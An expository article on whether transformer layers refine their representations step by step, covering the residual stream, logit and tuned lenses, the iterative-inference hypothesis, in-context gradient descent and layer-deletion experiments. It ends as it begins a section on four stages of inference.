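# Whether transformer layers refine representations step by step toward global consistency

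## What is being claimed, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, through a stack of layers. Almost all large language models are transformers; the largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them, so the vectors are a running total. This has encouraged the view that early layers produce a rough guess, later layers improve it, and the whole representation becomes stable and free of contradiction near the top of the stack.

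The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave an early version of this idea in *interpreting GPT* (2020), which examined GPT-2's intermediate states and suggested that the later layers were "refining these guesses in light of one another". Some recent texts go further and treat refinement as a consequence of the architecture. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) says the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise introduces the running total as iterative refinement, and infers from the additions that information can persist across many layers. These descriptions combine several claims that need different evidence, and most of those claims do not follow from addition.

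### The machinery

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. Each position in the text then has its own vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. These running sums are called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, meaning that it does no processing itself and that layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

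A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a position-wise network, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). With h(l) for the state of the stream that enters layer l, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the usual design like this:

- a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
- m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))
- h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The layer contribution is a(l) + m(l), which gives the short form h(l+1) = h(l) + contribution(l).

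Attention is the only place where information passes from one position to another. An attention sublayer consists of several heads. For each position, a head scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and adds a projection of that average to the stream. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier word, the head has in effect copied some information about that word to the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads of one layer are independent, because they all read the same input and their outputs are added together. If two heads in the same layer write conflicting information, only a later component can resolve the conflict, at the earliest the MLP that follows.

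GPT-style models also have a causal mask, which lets a position read only from itself and from earlier positions. If a text begins "The bank", the vectors at "bank" are the same at every layer whether the text continues "of the river" or goes on to discuss a loan. Later positions can encode which kind of bank is meant, but no layer can carry that information back to "bank". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, relies on the same fact when it traces how a small change to the stream affects the final state at the changed position and later ones. Not all transformers work this way. The tabular-data models studied in *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) operate on unordered sets of rows.

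The MLP applies the same function to each position's vector separately. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) says this stage refines the features of each token. Here "refines" means little more than "transforms", because nothing in the definition of an MLP requires its output to score better than its input on any measure.

Before each sublayer, a normalization step rescales a copy of the vector at each position, which the sublayer takes as input. The stream itself is not rescaled, and its length tends to grow as layers add to it. Csordás and colleagues point out that in an untrained network every sublayer's output has the same expected length, so later outputs turn the stream's direction less than earlier ones. Training can offset this by enlarging the later weights, though weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits this growth. Later contributions may therefore shrink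 relative to the stream because the stream is longer, even if the representation is not settling.

After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The update equation alone doesn't imply gradual change, because any sequence of numbers fits it. For example, 5, −40, 1000 can be written as 5, then 5 plus −45, then −40 plus 1040. A transformer differs in that it carries out the addition explicitly, so a layer that outputs zero leaves the state unchanged. This is one of two reasons nostalgebraist gives to expect gradual change. The other is weight decay, which penalizes the square of the weights, so ten layers that each do a tenth of a job together incur about a tenth of the penalty of one layer that does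 all of it. Both are decent reasons to expect small steps, but they aren't evidence about whether the steps improve anything.

Some recent models no longer use a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers, using a matrix of non-negative weights whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals, according to its developer Kimi (2026). *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each sublayer in this design receives a learned weighted sum of earlier outputs, whereas the standard design fixes every weight at 1. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Results from GPT-2 or Llama therefore need new tests before they are extended to these designs.

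### Reading a state before the last layer

Much of the evidence on refinement depends on interpreting the stream at intermediate layers. The most common tool for this is the logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist. It takes the state at layer l, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's output step early: softmax(W · Norm(h(l))), where W is the output matrix. This gives a next-token prediction for every layer. On a text containing "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction from GPT-2 was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". nostalgebraist also compared whole distributions and found that, after an abrupt jump at the first layer, they mostly moved closer to the final one layer by layer.

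The logit lens works only if intermediate layers store information along the directions that the output step uses, and in some models they don't. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible predictions from BLOOM and GPT-Neo this way, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the lens also fails on OPT. The lens can also give sensible words that are biased. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, found that on one logic test the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" over 90% probability whatever the question. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues trains a correction for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations*, replaces the skipped layers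 with their average linear effect, estimated over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which the skipped layers are treated as changing nothing. Even a clean logit-lens readout is correlational. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the decoded tokens show what one can recover from a state, which may differ from what the model uses.

### Five claims

With the parts in place, the popular statement splits into five claims.

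1. *Incremental updates*: each layer's contribution is short compared with the stream it joins. A layer whose contribution is as long as the stream refutes this for that layer.
2. *Refinement*: each layer improves some score chosen in advance, such as the probability of the correct next token. Layers that reliably worsen the score, or leave it flat, refute it.
3. *Convergence across depth*: contributions die away toward the top of the stack, so that further layers of the same kind would change little. Contributions that stay large to the end, or grow again, refute it.
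4. *Persistence*: what an early layer wrote stays readable, and later processing protects it. A later layer that cancels or overwrites it refutes this.
5. *Enforced consistency*: the parts of the representation that should fit one another do, and when one of them changes, later processing restores the fit or passes the change on. If an experimenter changes one part and the contradiction simply stays, the claim fails for those parts.

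When the score is the model's prediction error, refinement becomes the iterative inference hypothesis. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that each block updates the prediction in a direction of decreasing loss.

The argument from addition most plainly fails to show that information persists. If layer 3 adds a vector v and layer 20 adds −v, both terms are still in the sum, but the total holds no trace of v. Elhage and colleagues say only that information persists unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that they detect a feature and write its negative. A layer's output can also be in the sum without being available to later layers on its own. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) observes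 that layer 30 of a standard transformer cannot look up the output of layer 3 separately and gets only what has survived all the additions in between.

Csordás and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between a layer's contribution and the existing state as a rough gauge of what the contribution does to that state. A positive cosine suggests that the layer strengthens features already present, a negative cosine suggests that it erases them, and a cosine of zero suggests that it writes something new. They caution that when a layer erases and writes at once, the cosine will show only the erasing.

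The vocabulary of convergence comes from treating depth as time. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe a growing line of work that does this and regards the stream as a dynamical system. Such a system may have a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. In the strict sense, this requires applying the same rule repeatedly, as a looped transformer does by reusing the same block of layers. An ordinary stack has different weights in each layer, so layer 41 may substantially change a state that layer 40 leaves unchanged. Whether trained models come close to settling therefore has to be measured. Agreement between the logit lens and the final output is weak evidence of settling, since the two coincide at the last layer by construction. The readouts would eventually reach the final answer even in a stack that would have changed its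 answer again with ten more layers.

### Two small examples

In the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, each step covers half the remaining distance to 1. If the score is closeness to 1, every step refines. The steps also shrink, and the sequence converges to 1. Persistence fails, however, because the starting value matters less and less, as it must in any process that reaches the same limit from every start. Starting from 0.4, for example, the same rule gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.85, 0.925, which also approaches 1. The example involves only a single number, so it has no parts that could agree or disagree.

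Suppose two cells must hold different digits, and a rule leaves both cells unchanged. If both start as 1, the state is a fixed point and preserves what was written, but it violates the constraint. If they start as 1 and 2, the state is consistent only because it started that way, and the rule would not repair it if the 2 were changed to a 1. A rule that switches the second cell between 1 and 2 whenever the cells match does enforce consistency. It turns 1, 1 into 1, 2, and if someone then overwrites the first cell with a 2, it turns 2, 2 into 2, 1. A state can also stay consistent without converging. If a rule swaps the two cells at every step, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1 and then 1, 2 again, so the state keeps changing but always satisfies the constraint.

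The distinction between cells that happen to differ and cells that a rule keeps different also applies to language models. Two positions may both encode "Paris" because each copied it from the same earlier token. A snapshot of the residual stream is not enough to distinguish this from a mechanism that would restore their agreement if they diverged.

### Agreement between what?

"Convergence" can also mean that separately trained models end up similar. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that independently trained transformers learn different weights but end up with the same compact subspaces for a task. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and a deeper one, trained separately, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. Such similarity between trained models does not imply that the state settles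 within either one, since both could learn the same computation without its state ever settling.

"Global" is an even looser term. It can mean that readouts at different layers give the same answer. Xie and colleagues call this "internal consistency" and measure it as the share of layers before the last whose readout matches the final answer. A model could score 100% on this measure and still give a false answer. In their tests, prompting models to reason in writing improved accuracy but lowered the agreement between layers. Among the reasoned answers, however, the wrong ones tended to show less agreement than the right ones.

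Global consistency can also mean agreement across token positions, so that what the model encodes at a pronoun fits what it encodes at the name the pronoun refers to. Because of the causal mask, later positions can adjust to fit earlier ones, but not the reverse.

Consistency can also mean agreement across circuits, which are groups of heads and neurons that together carry out one piece of computation. One circuit might recall a sum from memory while another calculates it, and they could produce different answers. Rezaei Balef and colleagues treat the circuit view and the iterative view as compatible, and specialized circuits can write into a stream that later layers refine. The "global workspace" of the Anthropic study is a different idea, a small set of representations that many circuits can read. Being widely readable doesn't guarantee agreement, because two circuits can read the same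 vector and still produce incompatible results.

Finally, people call a model globally consistent if it gives compatible answers to separate prompts. The model processes each prompt in a separate run, and no layer in one run can read the residual stream of another, so any such agreement has to come from the shared weights. The question about iterative refinement is what a stack of layers can do within a single run, so it concerns agreement across layers, positions and circuits.

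## Refinement: does each layer improve the prediction?

The iterative inference hypothesis is the version of the refinement idea that measures refinement by prediction error. It comes from research on image classifiers, and the case for it in language models still relies on a derivation and a measurement from that research.

### Origins in image classifiers

Residual networks, or ResNets, are image classifiers whose layers add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. By 2016, experiments had shown that removing a layer from a ResNet usually did little harm, and that shuffling the layers of a 110-layer ResNet raised its error only gradually. These results are hard to reconcile with the usual account of deep learning, in which each layer computes a new and more abstract description of the image. On that account, removing one layer should ruin everything above it. This did happen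 in VGG, an older design without residual connections, where removing any layer from a 15-layer version raised its error to about 90% on a test with ten classes, which is chance level.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that consecutive layers estimate the same features. The first layer in a group gives a rough value for each feature, and later layers in the group improve it without changing what it represents. Formally, they proposed that the difference between a feature's value at any layer of the group and its target value averages to zero over many images. They tested this with 5,000 images on a 50-layer ResNet with four groups of layers. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer.

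The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody can observe the target value, so the natural substitute is the value at the end of the group. Even a random walk would then appear to converge, because a ten-step walk is usually closer to its endpoint after nine steps than after two.

### The derivation

A year later, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the unknown target with the loss, the number that training minimizes. Write F(l) for the contribution of layer l and L(h) for the loss that results from applying the output step directly to a state h. If the contribution is small, then

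L(h(l) + F(l)) ≈ L(h(l)) + F(l) · g(l)

Here g(l) is the gradient of L at h(l), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the dot is an inner product. When the inner product is negative, the contribution points at least partly downhill and the loss falls. Doing the same for every layer of a stack with n layers gives

L(h(n)) ≈ L(h(0)) + F(0) · g(0) + F(1) · g(1) + … + F(n−1) · g(n−1)

Training lowers the left-hand side. The layers can affect only the sum of inner products, so training favours contributions that make this sum negative. The most direct way is for each contribution to point against its own gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues define iterative inference as this movement down the loss surface.

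The formula is an approximation because it drops every term of second order and higher, so it is reliable only for small contributions. Suppose the state is a single number h, the target is 2 and the loss is ½(2 − h)². At h = 0, the loss is 2 and the gradient is −2. For a contribution of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.2, and the actual fall is 0.195. For a contribution of 1, the predicted fall is 2 and the actual fall is 1.5. A contribution of 5 has an inner product of −10 with the gradient, the most negative of the three, but it overshoots the target, moving h to 5 and raising the loss from 2 to 4.5.

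The derivation also supports weaker conclusions about single layers than people often draw from it. Training optimizes the layers' combined effect, so a stack whose loss runs 5, 6, 3, 1 does as well as one whose loss runs 5, 4, 2, 1, although its first layer makes the prediction worse. L(h(l)) is the loss of an early exit, which assumes, as the logit lens does, that the output step can decode every intermediate state. Ordinary training doesn't reward good early exits, because the output step is applied only to the last state.

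Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction with four ResNet designs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The cosine between contribution and gradient was negative for every block of layers, and most negative for the later blocks. The later blocks' contributions were also short compared with the state, so the approximation is reasonable for them. In two of the designs, however, the first block's contribution was up to twice as long as the state it joined, and removing that block made accuracy collapse. They concluded that early blocks can compute new representations, while later blocks mostly refine existing ones.

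They also looked at borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer, and found that the next block corrected many of them. We would expect this if the blocks take small steps that each reduce the loss. However, although the loss on training images fell at every late block, the loss on test images rose after the last one.

### A better lens, and the gradient test in a language model

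Belrose and colleagues extended the argument to language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. To follow predictions from layer to layer, they first had to fix the logit lens. They traced its failures to two causes. First, the updates from the later layers it skips may have an average far from zero, and the output step depends on that average. Second, the directions that store information change with depth, so the output matrix can decode an early state incorrectly.

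The resulting errors are large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's real one at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the input token at that position. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. It reports that in pretrained models, the state at a position stays aligned with the current token until deep in the network, and only then switches to the token that the model will output.

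The tuned lens adds a correction before the readout:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) replaces the assumption that the skipped layers add zero, and the matrix A(l) converts the directions used at layer l into those used at the output step. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained A and b at each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final distribution. They trained toward the model's output rather than the true next token so that training would not reward the lens for learning things the model had not. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned readouts had much lower error than the logit lens, and the error tended to fall with each layer. The lens also relies on directions that the model uses. When the researchers erased directions one at a time from layer 18 of Pythia 410M, those that mattered most to the lens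 tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

They then repeated the ResNet gradient test on the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's contribution and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. If the two were unrelated, it would be negative about half the time, so this is strong evidence that layers tend to push the loss down.

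The cosines were tiny, though, and never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. A cosine of −0.05 is an angle of about 93 degrees, with 0.25% of the contribution's squared length lying along the gradient. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss. Later layers may need some of it, but this test can't show whether they do.

Belrose and colleagues point out that random vectors would give far smaller values. Each vector in the test covered a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens and had 8,388,608 entries. For random vectors of that length, the 5th percentile of the cosine was −0.0006. This comparison is lenient because real states, unlike random vectors, concentrate much of their variation in a few dimensions. Pairing each contribution with the gradient from a different text would be stricter. Because each vector covers a whole sequence, the 95% refers to sequences, and a layer can move many individual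 predictions within a sequence the wrong way while its total contribution still points in a direction that lowers the loss.

### A layer as a step of gradient descent

The strong reading of the hypothesis is true in one family of small transformers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The task was linear regression. The input contained pairs (x, y) that followed an unknown linear rule, then a query x whose y the model had to predict.

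Gradient descent would solve this by starting with a guess for the rule and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the squared error on the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single layer of linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, can do the equivalent of one adjustment. The layer changes the data rather than storing the rule. It subtracts from each example's y the part that the adjusted rule now explains, leaving the remaining error in that slot of the residual stream. The query's slot starts at zero and receives the same kind of update, so it accumulates the prediction with its sign reversed.

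In a simple case, there is one example with x = 1 and y = 2, the rule is y = wx with w starting at 0, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(2 − w)². The gradient with respect to w is −(2 − w), so a step size of 0.5 adds half the current error to w at each layer. The last column of the table shows the prediction for a query with x = 3, whose correct answer is 6.

| Layers applied | Implied w | Error left in the example's slot | Loss | Prediction for x = 3 |
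|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 5.25 |

The contributions to the example's slot are −1, −0.5 and −0.25. Each layer improves the same estimate by the same rule, and a fourth would improve it further.

For a single layer, training does find such weights. von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random regression tasks, and its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones. The predictions also matched on inputs larger than those in training, where both methods got worse in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one such layer on linear regression data, the weights with the lowest possible training loss implement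 one gradient step.

Trained transformers match gradient descent less closely as layers are added. Trained multi-layer models generally outperform the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the x values at every step, which speeds up the descent. For a five-layer model, they had to fit ten numbers, a step size and a transformation strength for each layer. Restoring the softmax and normalization of a standard transformer made the agreement worse.

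When x and y arrived as separate tokens, as words do in a text, a two-layer model matched only one step of gradient descent, because the first layer copied each y next to its x. So even in this very favourable setting, the first layer was necessary for the second to work but did not itself bring the prediction closer to the answer.

A transformer doesn't have to iterate to solve regression, either. In the example above, w is y divided by x. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) explains that gradient descent replaces this division with repeated multiplication and addition, and that layer normalization can perform the division directly. It describes earlier work that used layer normalization this way to build a transformer with linear attention that approximates the exact solution without gradient descent.

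### Whether large models do this

von Oswald and colleagues limited their own findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether they extend to LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. One of their objections concerns training. The small models saw nothing but regression tasks in a fixed format, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Another concerns the weights. The construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. This counts against the particular construction more than against the general idea, since other weights might carry out the same algorithm.

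Shen and colleagues also found that reordering eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt changed the output probabilities. Batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. The result therefore rules out plain batch gradient descent, though almost any in-context method would depend on order, because the causal mask prevents the model from using later examples when it processes earlier ones. They also found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output distribution differently from running gradient descent on the same examples, and concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

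Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) observes that studies of in-context algorithms have largely inferred the algorithm from inputs and outputs or from constructed weights, without examining the model's internal states. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) treats the outputs of attention and of the MLP as approximate downhill steps on an assumed energy, a single number for the whole state, and derives new architectures from that assumption. Those architectures could work well even if standard trained models don't satisfy it.

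*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested models that take real gradient steps on their weights while processing a document. Models with ordinary softmax attention cut their loss by 5–20% and did better than the same models with the full text in context. The gain should have been much smaller if their layers already extracted everything that gradient descent could learn from the context. Hybrid models that use linear attention gained under 1%, and the paper's explanation is that their recurrent state already performs the adaptation. That fits the mathematics of von Oswald and colleagues, which is exact only for linear attention. But a recurrent state passes from one token to the next, so this adaptation runs along the text and provides little evidence about successive layers at a single position.

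Another way to test the idea is to add steps. If each layer is a refinement step, applying some layers again should refine further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) re-applies a chosen range of layers to the same state in off-the-shelf models, interpolating between states to stabilize the result. In the regression example, a fourth layer needs no such stabilization, although von Oswald and colleagues had to damp the updates when they re-applied a layer trained for a single step.

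### From falling loss to refinement

Nobody has shown that a large language model runs gradient descent across its layers, so most of the evidence for refinement in these models comes from reading out predictions at intermediate layers. Brothers and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, to supply the last word of each of 330 English idioms, and used the logit lens to compute the loss on the correct word after each layer. The median loss fell almost monotonically, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong.

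Any trained stack will show a lower loss at the end than at the start, because training forces the last readout to be good, while the first is made from little more than the current token and can't be. The informative part is the shape of the curve. Losses of 5, 5, 5, 1 would satisfy training just as well as 5, 4, 2, 1, so a steady decline is evidence against the possibility that the answer stays unreadable until the end. But the curve shows a median across idioms. The loss on any given idiom may rise at several layers, and the median can still fall throughout if those rises occur at different layers for different idioms.

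The loss could also decline steadily in a pipeline where no layer refines an earlier layer's estimate. For example, if a prompt asks for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands, some layers might identify Japan and later ones might recall the yen. Writing "Japan" into the stream could already raise the readout for "yen" because the two are related. The loss would then fall at both stages, even though they compute different things. Showing that layers re-estimate the same quantity, as they do in the regression example, requires finding out what each layer computes.

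The choice of readout also matters. Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied six transformers for tabular data, which take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. When they applied a model's original decoder to intermediate states, performance jumped at particular layers. When they trained a separate decoder for each layer, performance was already high in the early layers. The same states therefore suggest a sudden late improvement with the original decoder, but mostly early improvement with separate decoders. The researchers also measured how far apart the model places rows with different labels. This gap generally grew with depth, with some fluctuations, and in one model it jumped at the fifth layer. Whether a given layer "refines" can therefore depend on which of these measures is used.

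Brothers and colleagues also conclude that the speed at which the state converges on an output reflects how uncertain the model is. They support this mainly with an AUC of 0.92, which means that their measure ranks a randomly chosen pair of correct and incorrect completions in the right order 92% of the time. The measure is the last-layer loss on the model's own chosen word, which averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones. This is the ordinary confidence of the output and can be computed without any earlier layer, so the AUC doesn't measure speed, although the layer-by-layer curves for correct and incorrect completions do separate visibly. Brothers and colleagues call the study preliminary, and many of their prompts were single words that even a person could hardly complete.

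### Early guesses that later layers replace

The loss can fall because the layers are making the current best guess more probable or because they are replacing it with another. Suppose the right next word is "Paris". If its probability in the readout rises from 40% to 60% to 90%, the layers are making an existing guess more probable. If it rises from 1% to 5% to 20% to 60% while the probability of "the" falls from 30% to 25% to 15% to 5%, the loss also falls at every layer, but the later layers have replaced the initial guess, "the", with "Paris".

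Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models discard most of their early guesses. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked next token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in the language made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, about 80% of those common early guesses had been replaced. Early guesses outside the thousand most common tokens almost never survived. Results for the other models were similar. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", although in the terms used here, replacing 80% of guesses is mostly discarding rather than sharpening.

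It is also debatable whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, so when an early state holds little information about the next token, the lens does best by predicting overall token frequencies, which rank common words highest. Gupta and colleagues explain the model's own behavior similarly, arguing that common words are the best guess when little context is available. They also ran checks on the lens and interpret the results as reflecting the information in early states. But a state with little information does not necessarily contain a guess that later layers could refine.

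Their patching experiment, which replaces an internal state with one from another run, doesn't use the lens. They took the state at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B processed a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative". They then inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they did it past a transition around the middle of the stack, the model answered "positive" or "negative". Replacing an early state therefore made little difference to the kind of answer, because the layers above could rebuild what they needed from the rest of the prompt. That would be odd if those layers worked by improving the state they received. The experiment records only which set of options the answer came from, not whether the letter was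 still correct.

After the transition, the process is closer to refinement because the valid options already hold the top ranks and later layers reorder them. Even then, the top choice on multiple-choice questions kept switching between letters. Gupta and colleagues also argue that easy predictions form in fewer layers, but Csordás and colleagues reached a different conclusion for multi-step problems.

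### Tokens that settle late

If the last layers made only small changes to a nearly finished prediction, the readout should be close to the final one well before the last layer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens for which it isn't. They compared each layer's logit-lens distribution with the final distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence drops to 0.5 or below, and they call it a deep-thinking token if that layer is in the last 15% of layers. In a model with 36 layers, such as GPT-OSS-120B, that means layer 31 or later. In an example from that model, function words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while answers and tokens that followed an operator such as "+" or "=" settled late.

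Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens tended to be more accurate. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question from eight variants of reasoning models, on three tests of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science. The correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69 for the share of deep-thinking tokens and −0.59 for response length. The correlation for the share was negative in 2 of the 32 combinations of model and test, at −0.66 in one of them, although they describe the relation as consistently positive. Each correlation rests on only five points, because they sorted the responses into five groups and compared the group averages.

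This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that, among reasoned answers, the correct ones tended to show more agreement between layers. Both findings can be true because Xie and colleagues looked at the readout of the answer, while Chen and colleagues averaged over every token of a long solution. A good solution might contain more steps that need late computation and still end in an answer that settles early. Together, the findings mean that neither early nor late settling is in itself a sign of quality.

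Deep-thinking tokens suggest that some predictions change substantially near the top of the stack, where step-by-step refinement would lead us to expect only small adjustments. The measurement can't fully establish this, because it applies the output matrix to intermediate states without a trained correction. A token may count as late because its prediction was still changing, or because the prediction was complete but not yet in a form the output matrix could decode. The measurement can also count a token as settled too early, because it records the first time a readout comes close to the final distribution. A prediction that comes close at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 35 counts as having settled at layer 10.

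## Repetition, stages or averaging: what successive layers do

A falling loss shows that the stack as a whole is approaching an answer, but not what each layer contributes. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of the layers' roles.

- *Composition*: each layer builds more abstract features from the ones below it, for example going from syntax to meaning to reasoning.
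- *Smooth path*: the state travels along a curve from input to output, and each layer covers a short stretch of it.
- *Ensemble averaging*: many similar layers each estimate the same overall change with some error, and the errors partly cancel when the stream adds the estimates up.

Ensemble averaging is easy to mistake for refinement. Suppose the state has to change by 12, and four layers estimate the change as 10, 15, 11 and 13. If each layer adds a quarter of its estimate, the running total is 2.5, 6.25, 9 and then 12.25. The total gets closer to 12 at every layer, so the loss keeps falling, even though no layer uses the running total or corrects an earlier error. In the regression transformers of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, each layer computes its update from the error that earlier layers left.

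The accounts make different predictions:

| | Composition | Smooth path | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a deeper model adds | New kinds of layers on top | Shorter steps along the same curve | More estimates, each with less weight |
| Easy inputs | The state stops changing early | The state changes throughout | The state changes throughout |
| Directions of neighbouring contributions | No fixed relation | Similar | Nearly unrelated if errors are large |
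| Effect of removing a middle layer | Breaks whatever builds on it | Small error | Small error |
| Loss due to limited depth, with n layers | Depends on the data | About 1/n³ after full training | About 1/n |

On the stages account, different ranges of layers do different kinds of work in a fixed order. This is compatible with the other three accounts, since the layers within a stage could compose features, follow a path or average their estimates. Evidence for stages therefore doesn't show that layers refine anything, and stages could still exist if the layers within a range repeat the same kind of work.

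### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much individual layers and their order matter. They took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers and, without retraining, deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of varied text, the altered models generally kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. The damage was greatest at the ends of the stack. Deleting or moving the first layer severely impaired every model and spread its predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models but did little harm in GPT-2.

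Like the earlier ResNet experiments, these results count against strict composition, though they don't distinguish a smooth path from ensemble averaging. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that some layers commute, meaning their order makes no difference. But small steps would produce this result even if their order did matter. Suppose the state is 1, one layer adds a tenth of the current state, and the next adds 0.1. The result is 1.2 in the normal order, 1.21 in reverse, and 1.1 if either layer is deleted. A swap changes the result by roughly the product of two small steps, while a deletion removes a whole step.

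The robustness also has limits. The experiment removed only one layer at a time, and ordinary text contains many tokens that are easy to predict. Csordás and colleagues point out that in all earlier studies of skipped and reordered layers, performance fell much more on mathematics tests, such as the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, than on other tasks. One would most expect later steps to need the results of earlier ones in mathematics.

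Lad and colleagues also compared the outputs of the moved layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Before the midpoint of the stack, the output of an MLP that ran one place early was closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. Neighbouring MLPs in this range therefore seem to do overlapping work. Past the midpoint, a moved MLP's output stayed nearly the same as usual and was almost at a right angle to its neighbours' outputs. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a shift from iterative refinement to more specialized computation. This is roughly the reverse of the popular picture, in which refinement happens in the late layers.

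### Four stages of inference

From these results and others on 16 models in five families, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages.

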